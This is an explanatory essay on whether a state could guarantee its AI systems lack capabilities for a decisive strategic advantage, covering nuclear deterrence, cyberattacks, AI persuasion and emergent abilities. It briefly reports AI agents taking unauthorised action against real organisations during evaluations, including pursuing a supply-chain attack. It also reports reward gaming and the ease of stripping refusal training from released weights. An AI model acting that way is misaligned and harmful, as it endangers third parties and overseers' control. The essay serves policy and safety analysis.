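# Guaranteeing that AI systems lack capabilities that could give one state a decisive strategic advantage

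## What would be guaranteed, to whom, and why?

A capability guarantee is a state's promise that its AI systems cannot do certain things, even if their operators want them to. It covers capabilities that might let the state permanently overpower its rivals, such as designing weapons that upset the military balance or mounting devastating cyberattacks. The promise is an unusual form of arms control because it concerns what software can do rather than a stock of missiles that an inspector could count.

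This version of the idea comes from *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a policy paper on how the United States could convince other governments that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper defines powerful AI as systems that outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks, which several American companies openly aim to build. It focuses on the United States because the country has some chance of building such systems well before anyone else, and because a small lead might compound into a large one. The United States would make this promise to the governments of its adversaries, which in most writing about an AI race means China.

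Patell and Guest argue that a guarantee from Washington makes sense even though companies, not the government, are building these systems, because the government can buy what the companies make and may draw closer to them in future. The Defense Department has already made awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Rivals may also see little difference between the companies and the government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the achievement of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power.

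### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA) in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He described it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination", as quoted by Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis.

Patell and Guest use a later definition, taken from a forthcoming manuscript by Coates, under which a state has a DSA if it can secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and can sustain that position indefinitely. The most important addition is that the position must last, since Bostrom's wording doesn't rule out a domination that collapses after a year. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, had already suggested that domination might require safety from future attacks as well as existing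 ones, and that it may be a much higher bar than the power to destroy. Coates's definition also requires breadth, so a state that could win any war but could not get its way in trade or diplomacy would not have a DSA. It also drops the word "domination", so a state might meet the definition while other governments stay in office.

The same entry notes that a DSA depends on circumstances. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. This complicates a guarantee, because a skill that would be decisive against present defences may become ordinary once rivals have it too, and an ordinary skill can also become decisive.

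*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the label "dominance doctrine" for the reasoning that leads people to expect AI to produce a decisive strategic advantage. The argument starts from AI systems that can do AI research. Once they do most of that work, progress no longer depends on the speed of human researchers, and whoever reaches this stage first widens its lead over everyone else. The leader then uses its systems for military research and develops weapons and defences that let it neutralise an opponent quickly and with little harm to itself. It can then stop all other AI programmes and stay dominant. Each step depends on the one before it, and each is a conjecture.

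Patell and Guest do not endorse the doctrine. They call the capabilities speculative, say it is "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage will be possible, and report that Coates thinks it unlikely. Their argument requires only that a foreign government might come to believe the doctrine.

### Why a leading state would bind itself

Suppose a government expects the United States, and no one else, to have powerful AI soon. It cannot tell exactly what the technology will make possible, and it has poor means of finding out. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, treats detecting the first Soviet nuclear test as easy compared with judging exactly how far a rival's technology has come. In the days and weeks after that test, British and American weather aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive samples, but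 some senior officials in Washington still did not want to believe the result.

So the government has to plan around possibilities, the worst of which is what Patell and Guest call trampling, where the United States uses a DSA to threaten the country's survival. A lost trade dispute or a humiliating climbdown would not count as trampling.

Once the United States holds a DSA, by definition nobody can stop it. A government that means to resist therefore has to act earlier, while it still can. This is the logic of preventive war, in which a state attacks now to stop a rival from becoming overwhelmingly strong later. Patell and Guest think that an adversary might even risk nuclear escalation to avoid losing its sovereignty. Mateusz notes that a state which thinks it will probably win the race may still have a reason to strike, to push its chance of losing as close to zero as possible.

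A war with a peer or near-peer would do the United States great harm even if it won. If the United States doesn't want to dominate other states, or would give up the option of doing so to avoid such a war, it benefits from convincing its rivals of this. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint. They respond to the complaint that restraint is a concession to adversaries by saying that the benefit they have in mind is to the United States, and that there is precedent: at points in the Cold War, the United States shaped its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning a nuclear war.

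Opinions differ widely on how likely the war that restraint is meant to prevent would be, as Patell and Guest acknowledge. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that states fearing a rival's decisive advantage have gone to war in the past, but give reasons to doubt that this would happen again. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not end a rival's AI programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Still, they think a state might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if it could see that its rival's AI was improving explosively.

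The motive therefore depends on the possibility that a rival would attack. If no rival would, the United States would be giving something up for reassurance that it does not need. Rivals may also fear something that the guarantee does not address. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a separate analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Guest works, begins with the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. It counts two outcomes as disempowerment: the Communist Party loses power entirely, or China stops being a great power. Because a country can survive the loss of great-power status, a promise that it will not be destroyed would do little to reassure a government prepared to fight to keep that status.

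If the fear is of trampling, a public promise would be the easiest response, but a weak one. A state with a DSA no longer has to fear most of the penalties that make states keep their promises, and the leaders who made the promise in good faith may have left office or changed their minds by then. Patell and Guest therefore look at what they call foreclosure guarantees, which are steps the United States could take now to make trampling very difficult or impossible later, whatever a future president might want. They connect the idea with a paradox from the strategist Thomas Schelling, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A foreclosure guarantee could apply to weapons, such as missiles built to fire only in response to an attack, but the kind discussed here applies to AI systems.

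### How developers build an AI model

The core of an AI system is a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or other data and produces an output. What the function does depends on its weights, the billions of numbers inside it. Engineers set these numbers through training rather than choosing each one themselves. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The finished weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model or train it further.

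Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing and computer code, and it picks up facts and skills on almost every subject in the collection. They often call the result a foundation model. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025), from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes such models as learning a broad understanding of the patterns, structures and relationships in their data, and gives Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT as the best-known examples. It adds that people can customise them for many purposes, including military ones.

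Fine-tuning customises a model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, and a developer might fine-tune it on examples of declining a dangerous request. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score, or reward, is only a proxy for what the developers want, and Rendall and colleagues point out that capable systems often find unintended ways to obtain it. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human ratings to teach a model which requests to refuse.

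In a guarantee between states, the party making the promise holds the model's weights and can go on changing them. If a developer releases the weights openly, anyone can download the model, run it in private and fine-tune it. If the developer keeps them closed, they stay on its own computers, and users can only send requests and receive answers. This gives the developer some control over its customers, but it gives a rival state no protection against the developer, or against a government that can obtain the weights from the developer.

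### Two kinds of guarantee

Patell and Guest distinguish guarantees about capabilities from guarantees about propensities, following earlier work on testing models for extreme risks. A capability guarantee is an assurance that the systems cannot do the dangerous thing. A propensity guarantee is an assurance that systems able to do it will reliably refuse, even when their own operator asks.

Suppose an American officer asks an AI system to design a wonder weapon, a hypothetical weapon that would overturn the military balance, for example by disarming a nuclear rival. Disarming a rival would matter because nuclear deterrence is a key check on what even a technologically superior state can impose on others, as the Carnegie Endowment's Sam Winter-Levy told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Under a propensity guarantee, the system would have the knowledge to help but would refuse. Under a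 capability guarantee, it might try to help, but its design would contain errors it could not find or would stop where the officer's own engineers were already stuck.

An officer who asks a model for help building a weapon gets none if the model refuses or if it lacks the knowledge. The two cases differ once he has the model's weights and a team of programmers. Patell and Guest note that someone with access to the weights can cheaply undo the training that developers often use to produce refusals. The knowledge is already in the model, so the team only has to remove its tendency to refuse. A rival relying on a guarantee that the model will refuse (a propensity guarantee) would therefore need to know both that it refused on the day of inspection and that nobody has altered it since. If the model lacks the knowledge, the programmers have to add it, which should be harder. Much of the case for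 capability guarantees depends on how much harder, which is an empirical question.

It is unclear whether a capability guarantee counts as restraint. Restraint means declining to exploit a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), but if a state's AI systems lack every capability that would lead to a DSA, the state arguably has none to exploit. Patell and Guest acknowledge this difficulty and treat it as partly a question of how to define a DSA. The label would matter little to a rival, as long as the rival was safe.

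What a capability guarantee would require depends mostly on how dangerous capabilities arise. Patell and Guest think they may emerge as a by-product of AI systems becoming more capable in general, without anyone having asked for them. Guaranteeing their absence would then probably mean "actively removing or suppressing capabilities that would otherwise develop". Patell and Guest word this cautiously ("may emerge", "would likely require") and support it only by citing one earlier survey of language models. If they are wrong, and DSA-relevant capabilities appear only where developers deliberately train for them, developers could keep the guarantee by not doing that training, much as a government can give up a type of missile by not building it.

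They are frank about the obstacles, and name four:

- Nobody yet knows how to make an AI system refuse reliably, and users keep getting behaviour out of systems that the developers meant to prevent.
- A rival would need confidence both that the systems it knows about are safe and that no secret ones exist, and each is very hard to verify.
- An AI system that helps with science in general may contribute to inventions that a state could later use for trampling without any help from AI.
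- A system that honours the guarantee might still help to build a successor that does not.

The problem of refusals affects propensity guarantees, which is a fair reason to prefer capability guarantees. Verification and succession are problems for both. The problem of inventions may require the largest sacrifice from a capability guarantee, because the natural remedy is to widen the list of things the systems must be unable to do. Patell and Guest warn that constraints this broad could give up too much, since they might stop AI from helping with beneficial research that also has military uses.

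## Which capabilities would have to be absent?

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a position that one state holds in relation to others, so nobody can test an AI model for it. Testers can only check whether the model does particular things. A capability guarantee therefore needs a list of DSA-relevant capabilities, those that would make a DSA substantially more likely for whoever directs the AI system. Patell and Guest give the examples of designing wonder weapons, mounting devastating cyberattacks and running large influence operations.

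Whether any of these could really deliver a DSA is in dispute, and most of the argument is about nuclear deterrence.

### Weapons that could disarm a nuclear rival

A nuclear state's protection is its second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. While it has this, a rival's greater wealth gives that rival little power over it. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on the matters Russia cares about most. In the same interview, his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, named three ways to remove a second strike. The attacker could destroy all the weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike.

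*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that AI could make such a strike practical. The attacker has to do six things together: stop the rival from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, intercept any missiles it still manages to launch, and overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks that cost has prevented this so far, and that no law of physics rules it out.

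Pimpale's argument relies on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends to add a weapon with what the other must spend to cancel it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, building interceptors makes little economic sense. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware by an order of magnitude for the country with the better AI, while its rival's costs stay the same. If interceptors cost $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, building interceptors becomes rational. These numbers are only illustrative, but they require a hundredfold fall in the interceptor's cost, whereas the tenfold fall in his forecast would only bring it down to $1 million, the same as the missile.

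Pimpale's evidence on costs comes from two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% to 22%. Most of this is desk work that AI might do. The remaining 31% to 51% pays for making and launching the rockets, which involves welding, engineering and purchased parts. If the desk work became free and nothing else changed, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For costs to fall tenfold, the parts and factory work must become much cheaper too. Pimpale makes a fair argument that parts could. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost a few thousand, because the maker spreads the cost of testing and research over so few units. He gives less support for cheaper factory labour, and says that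 his forecast doesn't need any progress in robotics.

He imagines that cheaper hardware would make possible satellites and underwater drones that find and follow submarines, tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, and missiles accurate enough to need only small warheads. Such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, which he thinks would weaken the taboo.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that a nearly successful strike isn't enough. According to the 80,000 Hours (2026) summary *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, even if a strike were 95% effective, the surviving 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do vast damage to the United States. (In the interview, Winter-Levy talks of 90% destroyed and 10% getting through.) One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine may be enough to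 make victory meaningless. Nobody can rehearse such a strike either, so a president would have to fire hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons relying on an AI system's untested report that it had found every target.

Both sides accept that AI would help with the search, but they disagree about how the defender could respond and how much that would cost. Pimpale considers a rival that builds more silos, submarines and launchers, which are all expensive. Lalwani discusses netting over roads and dummy launchers, and Winter-Levy discusses playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. If these cheap tricks keep working, the cost-exchange ratio will continue to favour the defender however little a satellite costs, but Pimpale's case becomes much stronger if AI learns to see through them. The attacker needs near-certainty, so I think the contest tilts towards the defender,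 but I wouldn't claim more than that.

There is also an old disagreement about how much retaliation an attacker would accept. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most academics think the relative size of the surviving forces hardly matters once some are certain to get through. American policy has long followed damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. IAPS distinguishes a state with a DSA, which will get its way but may suffer great harm, from one with an "overwhelming" advantage, which gets its way with almost no harm to itself. A government that could disarm most of a rival's arsenal and was prepared to lose two cities might have a DSA without an overwhelming advantage, and its rival would have reason to fear it.

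Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, extends the doubts to war in general. He argues that competent enemies make themselves unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a deception that could have ended with the German army surrounded. An AI might have found the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed. Speed also has limits. In Ukraine, each side answers the other's drones with jamming and netting, and any system that gives one army an edge becomes a priority target, so the advantage lasts only as long as factories can replace the losses.

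This argument is persuasive about conventional war between rivals with roughly similar technology. It is weaker on nuclear weapons, because Weisiger assumes they are easier to hide than to find, and Pimpale expects that to change. The historical cases also come from wars in which both sides had time to adapt. Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that very fast AI progress could create periods when a rival hasn't yet caught up, although they expect armies and bureaucracies to adopt a breakthrough slowly.

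*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), illustrates the problem with a thought experiment about undersea sensing. If AI made research in the field ten times faster by 2030, the next decade would bring a century's worth of progress, and the navy's new missile submarines would face sensors that nobody expected until long after the submarines had retired. The paper lists when and how AI will speed up militarily significant science as an open question. In February 2026, it judged that either AI was not yet capable enough to change the foundations of national power or people had not found the right methods. Models have improved since then, so that judgement may be out of date. In June, Pimpale still described AI's abilities in electrical and mechanical engineering as much less mature than those in software.

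The capabilities that matter most for a guarantee are those that leave no visible trace. A rival can count satellites and interceptors, and a treaty could cap them. But the United States already collects more intelligence than its analysts can process, and Winter-Levy notes that other countries might not notice a sudden improvement in AI's ability to analyze it. The ability to find hidden nuclear forces in existing data therefore belongs near the top of the list. If Pimpale is right, the ability to make aerospace engineering cheap also belongs on the list, even though nobody would have to ask the AI for a weapon.

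### Cyberattacks

A state that could break into any computer might not need to win the contest between missiles and interceptors, because it could disable the networks that carry launch orders, or shut down power and banking until the other government gave in. Winter-Levy thinks cyber is the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, mainly by delaying a response while the attacker searches for launchers and submarines. Even completely disabling nuclear command might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if the leadership appeared to be dead.

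So far, states have almost always used cyber weapons for tactical ends. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Sulmeyer (2026) gives three reasons for this. Attackers struggle to predict the effects of their operations, to work within complex classification structures, and to assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale. He argues that AI will significantly expand what cyber operations can achieve, mostly by easing the shortage of experts, which he considers the tightest constraint.

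Plenty of expert labour would let a state steal and break more, but a disarming attack also needs predictability, and AI may help less with that. Malware aimed at a nuclear command network has to work when it is used, and the attacker can't practise on the real network because practice would look like the start of a war. Models of the network are only as good as the attacker's knowledge of it. Weisiger adds that even a very capable AI has no reliable way across an air gap, the physical separation of a critical system from outside networks, and that Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine but has not managed to disable the country. A decisive strategic advantage also has to last indefinitely, whereas *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists fleeting superiority among the characteristics of cyber conflict.

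AI models are getting better at hacking very quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on hacking exercises of graded difficulty. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

These exercises test skills one at a time, so AISI also built simulated networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model must carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, according to The Decoder. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos also completed "Cooling Tower", a range no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

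The same report measures progress by the length of the tasks that models complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would take. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and the two newest models then beat that trend. AISI doesn't know whether they mark a new, faster trend. They succeed so often on its longest tasks that the test can barely measure their abilities.

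The ranges are easier than an important real target. They are small, the model begins with access to the network, and AISI notes that they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) says that useful tests now probably need human defenders who can detect an attack and fight back, because the simpler settings have become too easy for the models. Booz Allen, a contractor with a commercial interest in the subject, found in August that only 1 of 18 models could carry out a complete attack.

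AISI has also encountered the skill outside simulations. During a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October 2026, AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. In September it had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took this kind of action in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Breaking into a hardened military network would take much more skill, but a rival reading these reports would have little reason to assume that AI systems will continue to lack it.

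A guarantee could draw the line at the threshold Just Security describes between opportunistic attacks and sustained campaigns with strategic impact. Its example is the 2015 breach in which Chinese intelligence spent months inside American federal networks and took the security-clearance files of millions of people. The loss was serious but brought China nowhere near a decisive strategic advantage. A limit at this level would therefore reassure a rival about a great deal of espionage that doesn't threaten its survival. It would also hamper defenders, who use the same models to find weaknesses in their own systems before someone else does.

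### Influence operations

According to Winter-Levy, the side with more resolve tends to win contests between nuclear states. An AI system that could weaken a rival's resolve, by turning its public against its leaders or its officials against one another, might therefore help a state win such a contest without disabling any of the rival's missiles.

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, so that the researchers could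 subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

The experiments gave the human persuaders several advantages. The researchers picked one group through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another group consisted of 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics, had paid time to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For a second experiment, 43 of them returned after about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

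| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. In the last experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers.

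The AI outperformed the coached debaters largely because it supplied more information, faster. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared.

Changing the minds of study volunteers falls far short of controlling a rival's politics. The participants gave the AI 15 minutes of attention on one issue, and nobody argued the other side. A foreign government can respond, including with its own AI, or end the conversation. The AI's lead was also somewhat smaller among people who already knew the issue well (5.4 points, compared with 7.0), and the officials who decide whether to resist an ultimatum know their issue very well. Weisiger doubts that any wording could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests,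 and expects people who suspect foreign AI propaganda to hold their positions more firmly. Winter-Levy calls the record of information operations against nuclear-armed states extremely mixed, and thinks even that is generous.

Influence looks like the weakest of these routes to a DSA, although AI has already reached expert level at persuasion, at least in text. Persuasion is also the hardest of these capabilities to remove, because a model that explains a subject clearly and marshals facts quickly will persuade people, and users pay for those qualities. A developer can cap the length and speed of the model's replies, but the operator can lift the cap, so the capability remains.

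### Why a fixed list may fail

A first attempt at a list might look like this.

| Capability | What a test might show | Why passing could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden nuclear forces | Analysts with the system locate decoys and dummy launchers no better than analysts without it | Real forces may hide less well than the dummies |
| Cheap military engineering | Engineers with the system design aerospace parts no faster or more cheaply | Savings may come from administration or production instead |
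| Strategic cyberattack | The system fails against a network with skilled, active defenders | The rival's networks may have worse defenders |
| Mass persuasion | The system persuades no better than human experts | A state could run a million mediocre persuaders at once |

Two entries in the last column depend on how good the rival's defences are. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the US Navy was rather good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The same sensors would have done much worse against American submarines. To set the threshold for "finding submarines", a tester would need to know how hard the rival's submarines are to detect today, which the rival is very unlikely to disclose.

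The threshold also changes over time. IAPS argues that supremacy depends on the gap between the two sides rather than on any particular level of AI. In cyber, that gap may be short. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed closed models by about four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The comparison didn't cover the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and a joint British and American assessment in July found that a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading American models. If the lag stays at a few months, a ban on today's best hacking skills will soon be a large sacrifice for the state that keeps it and little reassurance to its rival. If the leader's advantage grows, the same ban may be too narrow.

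Moderate capabilities can also be decisive in combination. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads. A first strike that destroys 90% of them leaves 30, which would still be catastrophic for the attacker. A missile defence that stops 90% of an attack by all 300 also lets 30 through. With both, only about three get through. Tested alone, each system might be judged unable to defeat a nuclear deterrent. Pimpale makes the same point without numbers, arguing that the better the missile defence, the less thorough the first strike has to be. A cyberattack that delayed the response by an hour would improve the attacker's odds further. The sceptics would reasonably answer that nobody could know either 90% figure beforehand, and that the errors add up too. But a list that treats each capability separately misses the possibility that several could be decisive together.

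Perhaps the list should name strategic skill rather than specific technical abilities. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a forum post by benwr, proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, AI systems better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. benwr has in mind the skills of outstanding generals, chief executives and statesmen: predicting how people and organisations will behave, persuading, delegating, building coalitions, and acquiring resources under plans that run for years. An agent with these skills doesn't need to be good at everything else, because it can pay or persuade someone who is. The post is about humanity losing control to AI agents, but the reasoning also applies to a state that directs one. Guaranteeing that the state's AI can't design a missile achieves little if the AI can organise human engineers who can.

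Commenters on the post objected that humans with their own AI tools would keep raising the standard, and that good strategy achieves little without money or power. The author agreed that the standard would keep rising, and replied that the definition already includes resources, so an agent confined to a laptop doesn't qualify. That is sensible, but it makes the idea harder to use in a guarantee. Because the United States has enormous resources, a model that is harmless on a laptop might qualify once the Pentagon adopted it, and a test of the model alone wouldn't show this.

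There is no public evidence that current systems have reached this level. People are beginning to try them as strategists. In July 2026 CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran an exercise in which members of Congress played the American side of a Taiwan crisis against an AI agent playing Beijing. Playing a role in an exercise is much less demanding than outplaying a real government for years. Pruet and colleagues leave open what would enable AI to exceed humans at devising strategy and negotiating tactics, a question they connect with both decisive advantage and better diplomacy. A state that kept this skill out of its systems would also give up the diplomatic benefits.

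## Why might these capabilities appear without anyone adding them?

Patell and Guest support the by-product claim with a footnote to the second point in Bowman's 2023 survey, *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*. Bowman, then at New York University and Anthropic, wrote that many important behaviours of these models emerge unpredictably as developers spend more on training. Developers could already forecast how well a larger model would predict text, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 using small models that together took about 0.1% of its resources. But nobody could forecast which tasks the larger model would manage, so Bowman compared paying for one to buying a mystery box. GPT-3's developers seem to have learned only after training it that it could pick up a practical task from a handful of examples, and people discovered its ability to reason step by step several months after its wide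 release.

The idea that these capabilities might appear without anyone adding them combines two claims, that nobody sought them and that nobody could predict when they would appear. If a state could predict when an unsought capability would appear, it could prepare to remove it. Without that warning, the state could be in breach of its promise before anyone in its government knew.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

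Most of the research since 2022 has been about when abilities appear. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Arithmetic is the standard example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a review of this research, reports that a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

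A less famous example from Wei and colleagues matters more for a guarantee, because it shows that capable developers can be wrong about what it would take to produce a missing skill. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meaning when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a different design as the remedy. Google then trained a model about three times as large, without the proposed changes, and it did better than chance.

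In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the sudden jumps came mostly from the researcher's choice of metric rather than any fundamental change in the model (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025). Suppose an answer has five digits, and the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the chance of a perfect answer, p⁵, rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. A test that accepts only perfect answers therefore shows little progress and then a jump, even though the model improved steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for its arithmetic, they found smooth improvement.

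Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six tasks, the probability models gave to the right answer was improving while their scores were still near chance. They thought partial credit did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. Berti and colleagues note that partial credit can also be misleading, because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong but misses by 7,000.

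I think the strict metric is usually the relevant one for a guarantee. A nearly correct attack on a computer network generally fails, so the attacker's usefulness to the state jumps when the last errors disappear. The smooth metric can still give warning. If Schaeffer and colleagues were right about every case, a developer could see a dangerous skill coming by watching the partial-credit scores.

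The choice of metric doesn't seem to explain every sudden jump in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models of three sizes at many points during training. On several tests, performance stayed near chance until the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, fell below a certain value, and then rose quickly. The jump remained under metrics that give partial credit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) seems right to conclude that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps, but that researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous measures and inside models during training.

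A third explanation, from Zhao, Qin and colleagues' *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), is luck. They took a small open model with half a billion weights, reset part of it at random, and retrained 80 copies on a mixture of news articles and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero because they never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, some copies still scored close to zero, while the rest scored at least as well as guessing. Above 20%, every copy learned the format. A model three times as large learned it reliably at 10%. The split between success and failure remained when they used a continuous metric. So the probability that a training run produces the skill can rise gradually, even though each run either produces it or doesn't.

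These are tiny models by current standards, and the skill is mostly answering in the right format. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds the same randomness in a different family of small models, and ties each sudden gain to the model learning which earlier words to use for the task. If anything similar happens in large models, a developer could find that a model lacks a skill, train a second model on the same data, and get one that has the skill. Tests on the first model would then be weak evidence about the second.

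Berti and colleagues also describe a study by Sun and Wang that examined thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks (standard tests used to compare models) and found no sharp transition on any of them. This result is compatible with chance jumps in individual training runs, because averaging over many models smooths out such jumps. It is therefore of little help to a government that has to make promises about one model. The government also can't rely much on trends from smaller models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) finds that, more often than not, no predictable law links a model's scale to its performance on a given task, and that a law that holds in one experimental setup may fail in another.

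None of this affects the claim that nobody set out to add the skill. GPT-3's arithmetic was a by-product of learning to predict text, whether it appeared suddenly or gradually. Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are entirely right about metrics, Patell and Guest's account would need only a small correction.

### How a skill arrives unasked

The simplest reason is that the training data already covers the subject. For instance, developers collect the published physics of underwater sound along with recipes and case law, without having to select the physics specifically.

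In a study summarised by Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large body of web text and tested whether models learned the facts in them. Models learned the facts only when the biographies exceeded a certain share of the mixture. Below that share, they memorised almost nothing from the biographies, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. There was a similar threshold for model size. A model has limited room for facts, and a small one performs better if it uses that room for common material. A specialist subject could therefore be in a developer's data for years with no visible effect, until the developer trains a large enough model on the same data.

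Training data is also the easiest of these causes to address, because a developer who knows which subject is dangerous can try to leave it out.

That remedy works less well when a benign task and a harmful one draw on the same skill. A programmer must find a software flaw and understand what it allows before either fixing or exploiting it. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that stood out on hacking exercises in the government tests. In Anthropic's own technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that the company "did not explicitly train" the model to have these capabilities. They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and add that the same improvements made the model much better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them.

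Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When the company repeated the experiment with its next model, Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working attacks. It also found flaws that no one had reported, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. Carlini and colleagues point out that a model can't have memorised a flaw nobody knew about. Leaving published descriptions of known flaws out of the training data might therefore not have prevented such discoveries.

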